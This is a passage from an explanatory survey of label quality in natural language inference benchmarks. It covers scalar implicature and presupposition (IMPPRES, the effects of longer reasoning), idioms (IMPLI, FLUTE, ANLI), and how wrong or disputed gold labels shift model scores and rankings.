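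| Collection round | Tagged for an exhaustive reading | Tagged for other implicatures, presuppositions and similar reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| All | 6.2% | 4.8% |

About 200 of the 3,200 development pairs therefore have the tag for exhaustive readings. Some of these pairs, like the one about linguistics, have labels that a logician would accept.

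The border between the two tags is also unclear. In one pair, Singh won "the award" for women's leadership in industry, and the hypothesis is that she won many such awards. The gold label is contradiction, which requires the reader to assume that this award was the only one. That assumption looks like an exhaustive reading, but the pair has the other tag.

In the first version of the study, the two experts reached a kappa of 0.47 for exhaustive readings but only 0.02 for the other tag. They agreed on that tag for 81.4% of the sampled pairs, almost exactly what chance would produce. If the main expert used the tag on about 5% of the sample, as in the full development sets, the second expert must have used it on about 16%. The percentages in the right-hand column could easily have been three times as high with a different expert.

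### Two labels for each pair in IMPPRES

Jeretič and colleagues built IMPPRES, a diagnostic benchmark of more than 25,000 pairs, by filling in sentence templates designed by linguists. They avoided choosing between the two standards by giving each pair in the section on scalar implicature both a logical and a pragmatic label. The table gives an invented example of each kind of pair whose labels differ.

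| Context | Hypothesis | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some guests left. | Not all guests left. | neutral | entailment |
| Not all guests left. | Some guests left. | neutral | entailment |
| Some guests left. | All guests left. | neutral | contradiction |
| All guests left. | Some guests left. | entailment | contradiction |
| Not all guests left. | No guests left. | neutral | contradiction |
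| No guests left. | Not all guests left. | entailment | contradiction |

Greg's pair has the form of the fourth row. In that row and the last one, the stronger statement is in the context and the weaker one in the hypothesis, and the two standards give opposite labels. In the other rows, the logical label is neutral. Six other kinds of pair, such as "all" with "none", are contradictions by both standards and show whether a model has learned what the words mean at all.

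Jeretič and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on MultiNLI and then tested it. On the pairs with "some" and "all", 55% of its answers fitted the pragmatic labels, 36% fitted the logical ones and 9% fitted neither. Its answers fitted the pragmatic labels more often when the weaker word was in the context than when it was in the hypothesis. With other scales, such as "or" and "and" or "good" and "excellent", it treated the two words as synonyms, so its answers there were not evidence about implicature.

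Having two sets of labels lets researchers see which standard a model follows and how consistently. With only one set, BERT would have scored either 55% or 36% for the same results, depending on the set used. But the labels come from linguistic theory, and nobody asked ordinary readers whether they would choose them. The templates also produce some strange sentences, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta", and people might have no clear intuition about these.

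The pragmatic labels are also more plausible for some scales than for others. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people reliably conclude "not all" from "some", but are less likely to conclude "not hot" from "warm". IMPPRES applies the same pattern of pragmatic labels to quantifiers, adjectives and verbs. Researchers have since made a separate NLI dataset for adjectives, SIGA (2024; cited in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, 2026).

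For presuppositions, IMPPRES has only one label per pair. "Jo has a cat" counts as an entailment of "Jo's cat yawned", "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?" This choice is debatable because linguists disagree about whether presuppositions are part of a sentence's meaning, and because a question can't be true or false, so the strict definition of entailment doesn't apply to it. BERT always labelled the presupposition of "only" as an entailment in plain sentences, but it almost never did the same for the presupposition of "both flowers" that there are exactly two.

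To find out whether BERT could have learned these inferences from MultiNLI, three experts in formal semantics and pragmatics read 200 pairs from the MultiNLI development set. At least one expert saw an implicature or presupposition in 42% of them, but two or more agreed on only 11 pairs (8 presuppositions and 3 implicatures). Only one of the 11 was of a type that IMPPRES tests. Jeretič and colleagues conclude that clear cases are rare in MultiNLI and that BERT probably learned about "some" from ordinary text during pretraining. Because the experts agreed so rarely, it is also hard to say with much confidence how many MultiNLI labels depend on an implicature.

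### Longer reasoning makes many models more literal

Kou and colleagues used IMPPRES sentences to test 40 open and seven closed reasoning models. In one version, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes that not all boys play. They compared the same model's answers with little or no reasoning and with long reasoning.

With longer reasoning, 30 of the 40 open models and GPT-5 read "some", "or" or both more literally, while four open models read them less literally. A second version of the test, which is closer to NLI, offered three choices and asked whether the implicature follows from the sentence. In that version, 21 of 24 models became more literal. The table shows the change in the share of "not all" readings, in percentage points.

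| Model | Yes/no question about the speaker | Three-way question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −38.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | −5.1 |

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows that answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. "Would you conclude that the speaker believes this?" encourages a pragmatic answer, while "Does this follow?" sounds more like a logic exercise.

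Kou and colleagues also cut off the models' written reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. Qwen3-8B gave the "not all" reading 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after the first 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and 1% after its full reasoning. It tended to favour the everyday meaning at first, then reject it after checking what strictly followed. In experiments with people, by contrast, participants tend to choose the "not all" reading less often under time pressure.

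With longer reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of indirect answers rose by 17.5 points, so the models' decline didn't extend to every kind of implied meaning. Unlike "Some boys play", which makes sense when taken literally, an indirect answer such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" makes little sense unless the listener works out what the speaker meant.

If the gold labels are pragmatic, as in Greg's case, longer reasoning will seem to make many of these models worse at "some". With logical labels, the same change in answers would count as an improvement. Kou and colleagues conclude that when both readings are acceptable, a single accuracy score can't show whether a model has changed its interpretation or lost ability. They didn't ask people the same questions, so their figures don't show how much reasoning brings a model's answers closest to those of ordinary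 readers.

Training can also push models the other way. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said instead, which is the second step in the reasoning about the cake. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 81.7% to 85.8% on a test of several kinds of implied meaning and from 82.7% to 86.5% on a test of indirect answers. On these two tests and a third, it came within a percentage point of estimated human performance. None of these tests is in NLI form, and they mark the literal reading wrong when the speaker meant something else.

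### Whether these words predict disagreement

Hypotheses containing "only" and similar words might divide annotators more if readers apply different standards to those words. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested this on the 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. A program sorted the hypotheses by whether they contained words that restrict which inferences are valid. If "Some dogs bark" is true, it stays true when "animals" replaces "dogs". With "No dogs bark", that replacement can make a true sentence false, but replacing "dogs" with "puppies" cannot. With "Most dogs bark", either replacement can make a true sentence false.

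The program found negation, "most", "only" or similar words in 555 hypotheses and none of these in the other 2,558. Annotators disagreed slightly more about the 555. Cliff's delta, which compares each hypothesis in one group with each in the other, was −0.284 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. Ignoring ties, a hypothesis with one of these words had higher label entropy than one without in about 64% of comparisons.

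Part of this difference comes from mixing two datasets, because SNLI has lower entropy and few such words. Within MultiNLI alone, delta for negation and similar words was −0.110, which is negligible on Choi's scale.

Choi then checked 300 of the program's decisions by hand. About one in nine of the hypotheses in the smaller group didn't belong there. In "People hiding in bushes to scare little children", for example, the program had treated "little" as meaning "not much". If the mistakes were in the most disputed pairs, correcting them could make the effect negligible. Choi had decided in advance to weaken the claim if mistakes could matter this much, and did so.

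The word classes explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in entropy. The kinds of disagreement also seemed similar in pairs with and without the listed words. For 498 of the pairs, VariErr includes the annotators' explanations and the labels they later withdrew. Among pairs with more than one label, 40% of those with the listed words had at least one withdrawn label, compared with 33% of the others. Explanations citing a logical conflict occurred in 23% and 21% of the pairs, respectively. Chance could account for both differences.

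The study provides less evidence about implicature than about logical vocabulary. It doesn't count "some" or numbers as restricting words. Among the hypotheses without restricting words, the 426 with "some", a number or a similar expression drew no more disagreement than the 2,132 without such an expression (delta 0.007). But the program checked only whether a word was present, and in many of these sentences the label probably didn't depend on it.

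An implicature can still divide people sharply. In one pair, the context says that tourist information offices "can be very helpful", and the hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. The votes were 25 for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction. Logically, the pair is neutral. "Can be" suggests "not always", which may explain the votes for entailment. Readers who took the sentence as general praise may have chosen contradiction.

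Choi alone wrote the program's rules and judged its mistakes. When Choi rechecked 60 of the hypotheses at least three days later, kappa was 0.93, but this measures only one person's consistency. A larger limitation for questions about implicature is that ChaosNLI contains only pairs on which the original five voters disagreed. If all five had taken "some" to mean "not all", as everyone who labelled Greg's pair apparently did, the pair would have been left out.

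## Idioms and other non-literal expressions

An idiom is a phrase whose meaning readers can't work out from its individual words, such as "kick the bucket" for "die". Annotators may disagree about a sentence containing an idiom because some of them don't know the expression, or because the sentence makes sense both literally and idiomatically.

The same pair can allow both a literal and an idiomatic reading. In an invented example, the context is "Rosa spent her first day at the spa in hot water", and the hypothesis is "Rosa was in trouble."

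| Annotator | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the idiom and reads it idiomatically | entailment | "In hot water" means in trouble. |
| Doesn't know the idiom | neutral | A hot bath has nothing to do with trouble. |
| Knows the idiom but reads the phrase literally | neutral | At a spa, hot water is probably just hot water. |

The two neutral votes look the same in the data, although one comes from an annotator who doesn't know the idiom and the other from a valid reading. Explanations may not distinguish them, because both annotators could write that Rosa was in a bath. Researchers could show annotators the dictionary meaning and ask again. Anyone who then switches to entailment probably hadn't known the idiom, but someone who learns it at that point might still prefer the literal reading. It is more direct to ask annotators what the phrase means on its own, after they have labelled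 the pair so that the question doesn't give the idiom away. Changing "spa" to "bank" would also help, because it removes the literal reading and leaves only the vocabulary problem.

Native speakers don't know every idiom. In *When Words Don't Mean What They Say* (2026), 15 Bangladeshi students explained 100 Bengali idioms without looking anything up and earned 83.4% of the points. An answer got five points if it was complete and precise, four if it was only correct, and one if it was purely literal, so 83.4% is not the share of idioms they knew. The average was 4.17 points, which means that at most about a fifth of the answers were purely literal or worse, and the real share could be much lower.

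Many idioms also have a plausible literal meaning. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) uses 245 idioms whose literal meanings people had rated as plausible. In running text, however, few sentences seem to support both readings. For *IdioLink* (2026), three annotators checked 1,300 texts, each meant to use an expression in one clear sense, and found 16 ambiguous uses. NLI contexts may be ambiguous more often, because many are single sentences without surrounding text.

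### An assassinated journalist in ANLI

Nie and colleagues give an example from ANLI's first collection round. The context describes the Mexican journalist Roberto Javier Mora García and mentions his assassination. The hypothesis is "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The writer intended entailment, the model predicted neutral, and both verifiers chose entailment.

An assassination is a killing by someone else, so "another individual" is right. To lay waste to something is to destroy it, and destroying a person can mean killing him. That last step is the weakest because "lay waste to" normally refers to land or cities, so a strict reader could object that killing one man isn't laying waste to him.

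"Laid waste" has no sensible literal reading here, so the sentence isn't ambiguous in the way the one about Rosa is. A verifier who had never heard the phrase could have guessed its meaning from the assassination, so the verifiers' agreement doesn't show that they knew it. The writer thought the model had failed because it didn't recognise the phrase. That is a plausible guess, but nobody tested it by changing the phrase to "killed".

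In another pair, from the third round, a man hunts for his money and finds that it has all been spent. The hypothesis is "The money got up and walked away." The gold label is neutral, and the model predicted contradiction, which is reasonable if one takes the sentence literally. Even readers who know the idiom could choose different labels. The label could be entailment if the phrase means only that the money has disappeared, but if it means that someone stole the money, the label depends on who spent it.

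Williams and colleagues use their idiom tag for "idioms or opaque multiword expressions". In their example, a team was losing but managed to win, and the hypothesis is that it "rose to the occasion". They report idioms in under 10% of the development pairs, but their detailed figures are much lower: 0.3% in round 1, 1.7% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3, or about 46 of the 3,200 pairs. Even this count is uncertain, because the two experts often tagged different pairs, with a kappa of 0.27 in the first version of the study.

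The tag leaves out idioms that don't affect the label. *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) quotes a MultiNLI context in which a speaker doubts that some teachers can do "a bang-up job" but calls others "just wonderful". The hypothesis is that all teachers are bad. A reader who doesn't know that "bang-up" means excellent will still reject the hypothesis because the speaker calls some teachers wonderful.

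Nobody seems to have measured how much of the disagreement in NLI comes from idioms. Jiang and de Marneffe's ten sources of disagreement don't include them, and a disputed idiom would probably fall under word meaning. ANLI's idiom tag marks labels that depend on an idiom, but not whether people disagreed. Measuring the effect would take idiom tags, many votes and a vocabulary check, all on the same pairs.

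### Labelling idiomatic and literal uses in phases

Researchers have measured agreement on the narrower question of whether a phrase is idiomatic or literal in a particular sentence. Haagsma, Nissim and Bos (2019), in *Casting a Wide Net*, call phrases that can be either "potentially idiomatic expressions". For example, "see the light" can mean finally understanding an explanation or literally seeing sunlight.

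They took 591 idioms that appear in three dictionaries and used software to search 45 British documents for sentences containing the same words. This produced 2,239 candidates. Annotators decided whether each candidate was really the expression in question and, if so, whether its use was idiomatic, literal or something else, such as wordplay. They could also mark it as unclear. The work had four steps:

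1. In a pilot, three annotators labelled the same 100 candidates, then discussed the results and improved the guidelines.
2. Pairs of annotators labelled another 1,000, in two batches of 500.
3. One annotator labelled the remaining 1,139 alone.
4. The annotators discussed every disagreement and unclear case until they agreed. They now saw text from before and after the sentence, which they hadn't seen before.

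| Batch | Fleiss' kappa, is it the expression? | Agreement, idiomatic or literal? | Fleiss' kappa, idiomatic or literal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | 0.74 | 82% | 0.65 |
| First 500 | 0.91 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Second 500 | 0.88 | 79% | 0.63 |

The last two columns cover only candidates that all annotators in a batch accepted as the expression, so they leave out some difficult cases.

The drop in agreement in the second batch came almost entirely from one phrase, "on the ground". Without it, kappa was 0.77. The annotators knew the phrase but disagreed about when it was literal and when it was idiomatic. Both senses can apply at once, as when aid workers are "on the ground" in a disaster zone. This is a third cause of disagreement, and a rule in the guidelines could remove it.

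After the discussions, no use remained unclear. Of the 1,050 genuine expressions, 577 were idiomatic, 439 literal and 34 something else. The extra text probably helped, but the pressure to agree may have too, and the procedure can't separate the two effects. The check on the third step was also weak. Haagsma and colleagues found that the lone annotator had labelled about the same share of expressions idiomatic as the groups had (55.9% against 53.9%), but an annotator can match the overall share while mislabelling many individual sentences.

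Haagsma and colleagues kept disputed cases in their idiom dataset because they expected these to be the most interesting. One was the headline "Why not cut the Mustard?", above an article about dropping a character from the board game Cluedo. An earlier dataset, from the 2013 SemEval research competition, excludes unclear and disputed cases. NLI pairs built from data filtered in this way will lack many of the sentences most likely to divide annotators.

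### How IMPLI's pairs were made and checked

Stowe, Utama and Gurevych (2022) built *IMPLI*, an English NLI dataset, from the SemEval data and two other idiom corpora. It has 24,029 semi-automatic pairs and 1,831 handwritten ones. It uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and the second combines neutral and contradiction.

Two graduate students in linguistics corrected 697 dictionary definitions so that each gave the right meaning and fitted grammatically in place of its idiom. A program then replaced the idioms with these definitions in sentences already marked as figurative or literal in the corpora. The new sentence should follow from the original if the idiom was used figuratively, but not if it was used literally. For example, "There's a marina down in the docks" uses the phrase literally, so it doesn't entail "There's a marina down under scrutiny."

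The students also invented wrong definitions that might convince someone who had never heard the idiom, such as "tailor" for "man of the cloth" (a clergyman) and "bathe" for "come clean" (confess). An annotator who shared the misunderstanding would label such a pair as entailment. For metaphors, the students replaced a word in a short phrase, turning "drop prices" into "reduce prices". They wrote more pairs of both kinds by hand.

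The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that Stowe and colleagues trained on MultiNLI. Guessing would give 50%.

| Kind of pair | Example of the change | Pairs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idiom, entailment, correct definition | knocked out cold → knocked unconscious | 16,652 | 87% |
| Idiom, entailment, handwritten | pissed off → irritated | 532 | 89% |
| Idiom, non-entailment, literal use | in the docks → under scrutiny | 886 | 54% |
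| Idiom, non-entailment, invented definition | taking a bow → apologizing | 6,116 | 42% |
| Idiom, non-entailment, opposite meaning | makes the grade → fails | 375 | 78% |
| Idiom, non-entailment, handwritten | weathered the storm → calmed the storm | 254 | 35% |
| Metaphor, entailment, word replaced | blow your paycheck → waste your paycheck | 375 | 94% |
| Metaphor, entailment, handwritten | treads warily → proceeds warily | 388 | 87% |
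| Metaphor, non-entailment, handwritten | the gun kicked → the mule kicked | 282 | 84% |

The model tended to label a pair as entailment when the two sentences shared most of their words. This raises its accuracy on entailment pairs, so the high scores there are weak evidence that it understood the idioms. Adding idiom pairs to its training data helped little. On non-entailments with idioms it hadn't seen in training, accuracy never rose much above chance.

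Stowe and colleagues expected idioms with a fixed form to be easier for the model than those that vary, such as "spill the beans", which can become "the beans that were spilled". On literal uses, they found a weak correlation (0.19) in the opposite direction. They suggest that the model had memorised the figurative meaning of fixed idioms and applied it even where the words were literal.

Non-entailments were also harder to make, because phrases often have a different grammatical role when used literally. Replacing "out of this world" with "wonderful" turns "These point out of this world" into "These point wonderful". Other matches contained the same words but not the expression, like "to die for" in "this one has to die for the other one to live". Grammatical filters removed such cases, leaving 886 pairs from literal uses and 16,652 from figurative ones. Neutral pairs are especially difficult.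 Chakrabarty and colleagues had made non-entailments by swapping in a word with the opposite meaning, which suits contradictions, but they point out that small word changes can easily make a neutral hypothesis ungrammatical or incoherent.

IMPLI has no agreement coefficient because the students wrote text rather than choosing labels. They did judge whether the intended label was right for samples of 100 semi-automatic pairs of each kind, and an expert settled their disagreements. The labels were valid for 88% of the idiom entailments, 90% of the idiom non-entailments and 97% of the metaphor entailments. Stowe and colleagues don't report how often the students disagreed, and they don't describe a similar check for the handwritten pairs. The students also judged pairs built from their own definitions, so their judgements weren't independent.

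If 12% of the idiom entailments are mislabelled, a model that judged every pair correctly would score only 88% on them, one point above RoBERTa's 87%. But too few of the non-entailments were invalid to explain the scores of 42% and 54% on them.

### FLUTE and newer models

For *FLUTE*, Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-3 write most of the text. Given an idiom and its meaning, GPT-3 wrote one literal context that entails the idiomatic sentence and one that contradicts it. In one example, the hypothesis is that Lady Southridge is wringing her hands, "trying to grasp at straws". She is desperately trying to save the situation in one context and doing nothing about it in the other. Three experts checked all the sentences and edited 23% of them. That figure measures how much correction GPT-3's output needed, but not whether the experts agreed. FLUTE's 2,000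 idiom pairs have no neutral label, so anyone relabelling them without knowing an idiom would have to guess.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested newer models on IMPLI's metaphor pairs and four other datasets. Qwen2.5-72B scored highest on the IMPLI pairs, at 95%. When another language model rewrote the metaphorical sentences literally, Qwen's accuracy fell to 88%, so the metaphors can't have been the main difficulty. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that shared words and sentence length matter more. But the rewritten pairs kept their old labels, so any paraphrase that changed the meaning would also have lowered the score. The study didn't include IMPLI's idiom pairs, on which RoBERTa had done worst.

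Models still do poorly on literal uses of idioms in other tasks. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares how well models understand figurative and literal uses. On literal uses, GPT-5.2 scored 53%, Gemma-3 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51%. When asked what an idiom means without any context, all three strongly preferred the figurative meaning. Models with a weaker preference did better on literal uses, which fits Stowe and colleagues' suggestion about memorised meanings.

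### Idioms in other languages

For *Wisdom in Unity* (2026), annotators labelled 83 proverbs that exist in Arabic, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. They agreed on whether a proverb was figurative or literal 81.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63, the same as in Haagsma and colleagues' worst batch. When they could choose several labels for the kind of figurative meaning, their full sets of labels matched only 55.4% of the time.

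Translation adds another problem, which Brglez and Vintar (2025) found when they adapted two English multiple-choice tests of implied meaning into Slovene for *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*. In one question, a mother says of her son's new girlfriend, "This young lady is 100% polyester." They replaced this with a Slovene idiom, literally "she's playing blind mice", which suggests that the girlfriend isn't sincere. If the translators of an NLI benchmark kept the English wording instead, none of the annotators might know the expression. They could then agree perfectly on neutral for a pair that is an entailment in English.

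## What label quality does to benchmark scores

If 5% of a benchmark's gold labels are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%. To score higher, a model has to give some of the same wrong answers as the annotators.

Random label errors lower scores but rarely change which model comes first. Suppose a random 5% of the gold labels are wrong, and the models' mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong labels. A model that is right about 90% of the pairs then scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 85.75%. The second term covers pairs on which the model chooses the same wrong label as the annotators. A model that is right about 80% of the pairs scores 76.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.25, and the order stays the same.

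Label errors can change the ranking of models if one model makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose annotators mislabelled 50 of 1,000 pairs. Model A labels all 50 correctly, while model B gives the annotators' wrong label for 40 of them.

| | Right on the 950 correctly labelled pairs | Right on the 50 mislabelled pairs | True accuracy | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
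| Model A | 910 | 50 | 96% | 91% |
| Model B | 900 | 10 | 91% | 94% |

Model B scores three points higher although it is right less often. This is most likely to happen when a model has trained on other labels from the same annotators and learned their habits.

### Scores on a few dozen pairs

Scores for a single phenomenon depend on far fewer pairs. A phenomenon that occurs in 3% of ANLI's 3,200 development pairs is tested on 96 pairs. For a model that scores 80% on them, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 96), or about 8 points either way, even if every label is correct. The table applies the same formula to the tags that Williams and colleagues gave the ANLI pairs.

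| Tag | Pairs (approximate) | Margin for a score of 80% | Effect of changing one label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaustive reading | 198 | 5.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Other implicatures and presuppositions | 154 | 6.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Idiom | 46 | 11.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Idiom, first collection round only | 3 | too few to calculate | 33 points |

These margins allow only for chance in which pairs ended up in the set, not for the expert's choice of tags. They also assume the gold labels are right, which is least certain for these phenomena. If careful readers could defend another label on 20 of the 198 pairs with exhaustive readings, a model's score on those 198 pairs could move by up to ten points depending on who labelled them.

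*CURRICULUM* (Chen and Gao, 2022) avoided tiny subsets by collecting a separate dataset for each of 36 phenomena. Many of these datasets came from other tasks, such as question answering, and a program converted them into hypothesis-context pairs with as little human work as possible. This produces many more pairs, but the accuracy of their labels depends on the conversion rules. If a rule mislabels one pair in ten, adding pairs makes the score more precise without correcting the error. None of the 36 categories is named for implicature or idioms.

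### New majorities for old labels

ChaosNLI has 100 new votes per pair for pairs whose old gold labels came from 3–2 votes, so researchers can use it to test how changing the labels affects scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) scored six language models on these pairs against both the old gold labels and the new majority labels.

| Model | MultiNLI, old labels | MultiNLI, new labels | SNLI, old labels | SNLI, new labels |
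| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The six models in Madaan and colleagues' table average 55.9% on MultiNLI with the old labels and 60.0% with the new ones, a gain of 4.1 points, but they report an average gain of just over five points, from 50.9% to 55.9%. On SNLI the average hardly changes.

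Revision changed 32% of the MultiNLI labels, but a model's score can still change by only a few points, because a changed label can lower the score as well as raise it. Llama 3.1 405B gained 5.6 points. Dividing that gain by the 32% of labels that changed shows that, on those pairs, its answers matched the new label about 18 percentage points more often than the old one. Mixtral 8x7B matched the old labels more often, so its score fell.

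On MultiNLI, Llama 3.1 70B overtook Mixtral 8x22B, and Mistral 7B overtook Mixtral 8x7B. Their leads are 0.5 and 1.7 points, and each score has a margin of error of more than two points, so either new order could be wrong. The order on SNLI stayed the same.

The effect on a whole benchmark would be much smaller. ChaosNLI's pairs make up about 16% of MultiNLI's development set, so a gain of 5.6 points on them adds about 0.9 points to the overall score. That is too little to matter when models score 60%, but it could change the ranking of two models that both score around 90%.

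Madaan and colleagues also read 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had apparently got wrong, and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one pair, the context is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label and the new majority label are both contradiction, but the model chose neutral, as did 31 of the 100 annotators. In another pair, the context is that someone thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that they thought they would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The old gold label is neutral, but the model chose entailment, as did 66 annotators.

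This suggests that few of the model's errors on MultiNLI were simple mistakes. But the researchers knew the model had disagreed with the label when they looked for ambiguity, and they don't report reading a matching set of 40 pairs that it got right. They do give one example of such a pair, which shows that ambiguity can also raise a score. The context is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the hypothesis is that this is how things are "and there are no apologies about it". The model got credit for choosing contradiction, although 48 annotators chose entailment and only 40 chose contradiction.

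### When models question the labels and experts decide

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* tests what happens when experts recheck labels that differ from those given by language models. It uses four datasets from TRUE, a collection for judging whether a text is consistent with its source. This task is close to NLI with two labels, entailment and everything else.

They took 160 examples from each dataset and had four models label them: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They averaged the models' probabilities over several prompts to get one joint answer. When that answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

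| Dataset | Task | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts found wrong | Disputes the models won (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The experts overturned about 84 of the 640 labels. One was an "inconsistent" label for the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016", although the source text calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. Other cases must have been less clear, because the two experts agreed on only 76% of the examples before their discussion (a kappa of 0.49). Some of the "errors" may therefore be cases where two labels were defensible.

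The corrections changed the scores considerably. The ranks in the table cover nine models and depend on how well each model's confidence separates consistent from inconsistent texts, so they don't follow accuracy exactly.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Rank before | Rank after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 83% | 3 | 1 |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on NLI data first | 87% | 87% | 1 | 2 |
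| PaLM 2 | 71% | 81% | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 55% | 7 | 6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 76% | 73% | 2 | 8 |

DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from second place to eighth. It had been trained on other examples from the same four datasets, so it may have learned the original annotators' mistakes, like model B in the invented example. But the correction method also favoured the large models, because their disagreement determined which labels the experts checked.

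### The bias in rechecking only disputed pairs

Suppose a model's answers match the gold label on 900 of 1,000 pairs, for a score of 90%. Experts recheck the other 100 and decide that the model was right on 40 of them, which raises its score to 940 of 1,000, or 94%. Nobody rechecked the 900 matches, though, and the model may have made the same mistake as the annotators on some of them. If they share 18 errors, the model is right on 940 − 18 = 922 pairs, or 92.2%.

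A recheck of this kind can raise the model's score but never lower it. In the TRUE study, the joint answer of the four models matched about 458 of the 640 original labels, and the experts saw none of those examples. By this calculation, the joint answer's accuracy rose from 72% to 85%. If the label and the models were both wrong in 2% of the matches, the correct figure would be 83%, and most of the gain would remain. Nobody knows the real share, but there are reasons to expect some shared errors. For example, annotators and models both tend to accept a hypothesis that repeats the words of the context.

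Rechecking only the pairs where one model's answer differs from the label distorts comparisons between models even more, because a second model gets no credit for correct answers where the first model matched a wrong label. It is fairer to recheck every pair where any model's answer differs from the label, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be fairly large. If experts read 200 of the 900 matches and find four errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%, which puts the model's score between 89.5% and 93.5%.

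Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an existing one and use a third test to settle disagreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes 86 disagreements between two tests for respiratory infections. The third test agreed with the new one in 55 of them. The researchers reported this but left their results unchanged, because they had used the third test only on disputed samples and it could be wrong too. Benchmark makers could similarly publish the original score next to the corrected one.

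### What newer models score

The models in both relabelling studies date from 2023 and 2024. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models, most of them newer, on MultiNLI and ANLI. They also wrote new pairs that no model could have seen in training. The table shows five of the eight and, for comparison, RoBERTa, a small, older model trained on NLI data.

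| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds | New pairs in MultiNLI's style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 56.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 98.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% | 98.2% |

The study doesn't include Claude, Gemini or GPT-6, and only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, so these figures are not the best that models could do in late 2026. Still, models have clearly improved on ANLI. The ANLI-trained models that Chen and Gao used in 2022 scored 54% and 55%, and none of Madaan and colleagues' models scored above 70% on ANLI's third round.

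Wrong labels probably explain only part of the remaining errors. Estimates for ANLI's development sets range from about 2% to 7% wrong labels, with another 3% of pairs ambiguous. Even if Grok 4.7 were marked wrong on all of those pairs, they would account for at most about 10 of the 22 percentage points it is missing.

On MultiNLI, however, Grok 4.7 scored 16 points lower than the much older RoBERTa, which had trained on MultiNLI's own labels. This may be because reasoning makes many models read more literally, while MultiNLI's annotators often went by everyday standards. If so, better reasoning can lower a MultiNLI score, but nobody has tested this explanation on Grok's answers. Grok was also tested on only 400 pairs from each benchmark, which gives a margin of error of about four points.

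High scores on MultiNLI can also mislead even when every label is correct. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple program to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 54% of the MultiNLI pairs and 42% to 43% of the ANLI pairs. Guessing would give about 33%. When they deleted every noun from the pairs, the models that answered without reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their advantage over chance on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The models could still use clues in the writers' wording, which correcting labels doesn't remove.

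### One label, fewer pairs or several labels

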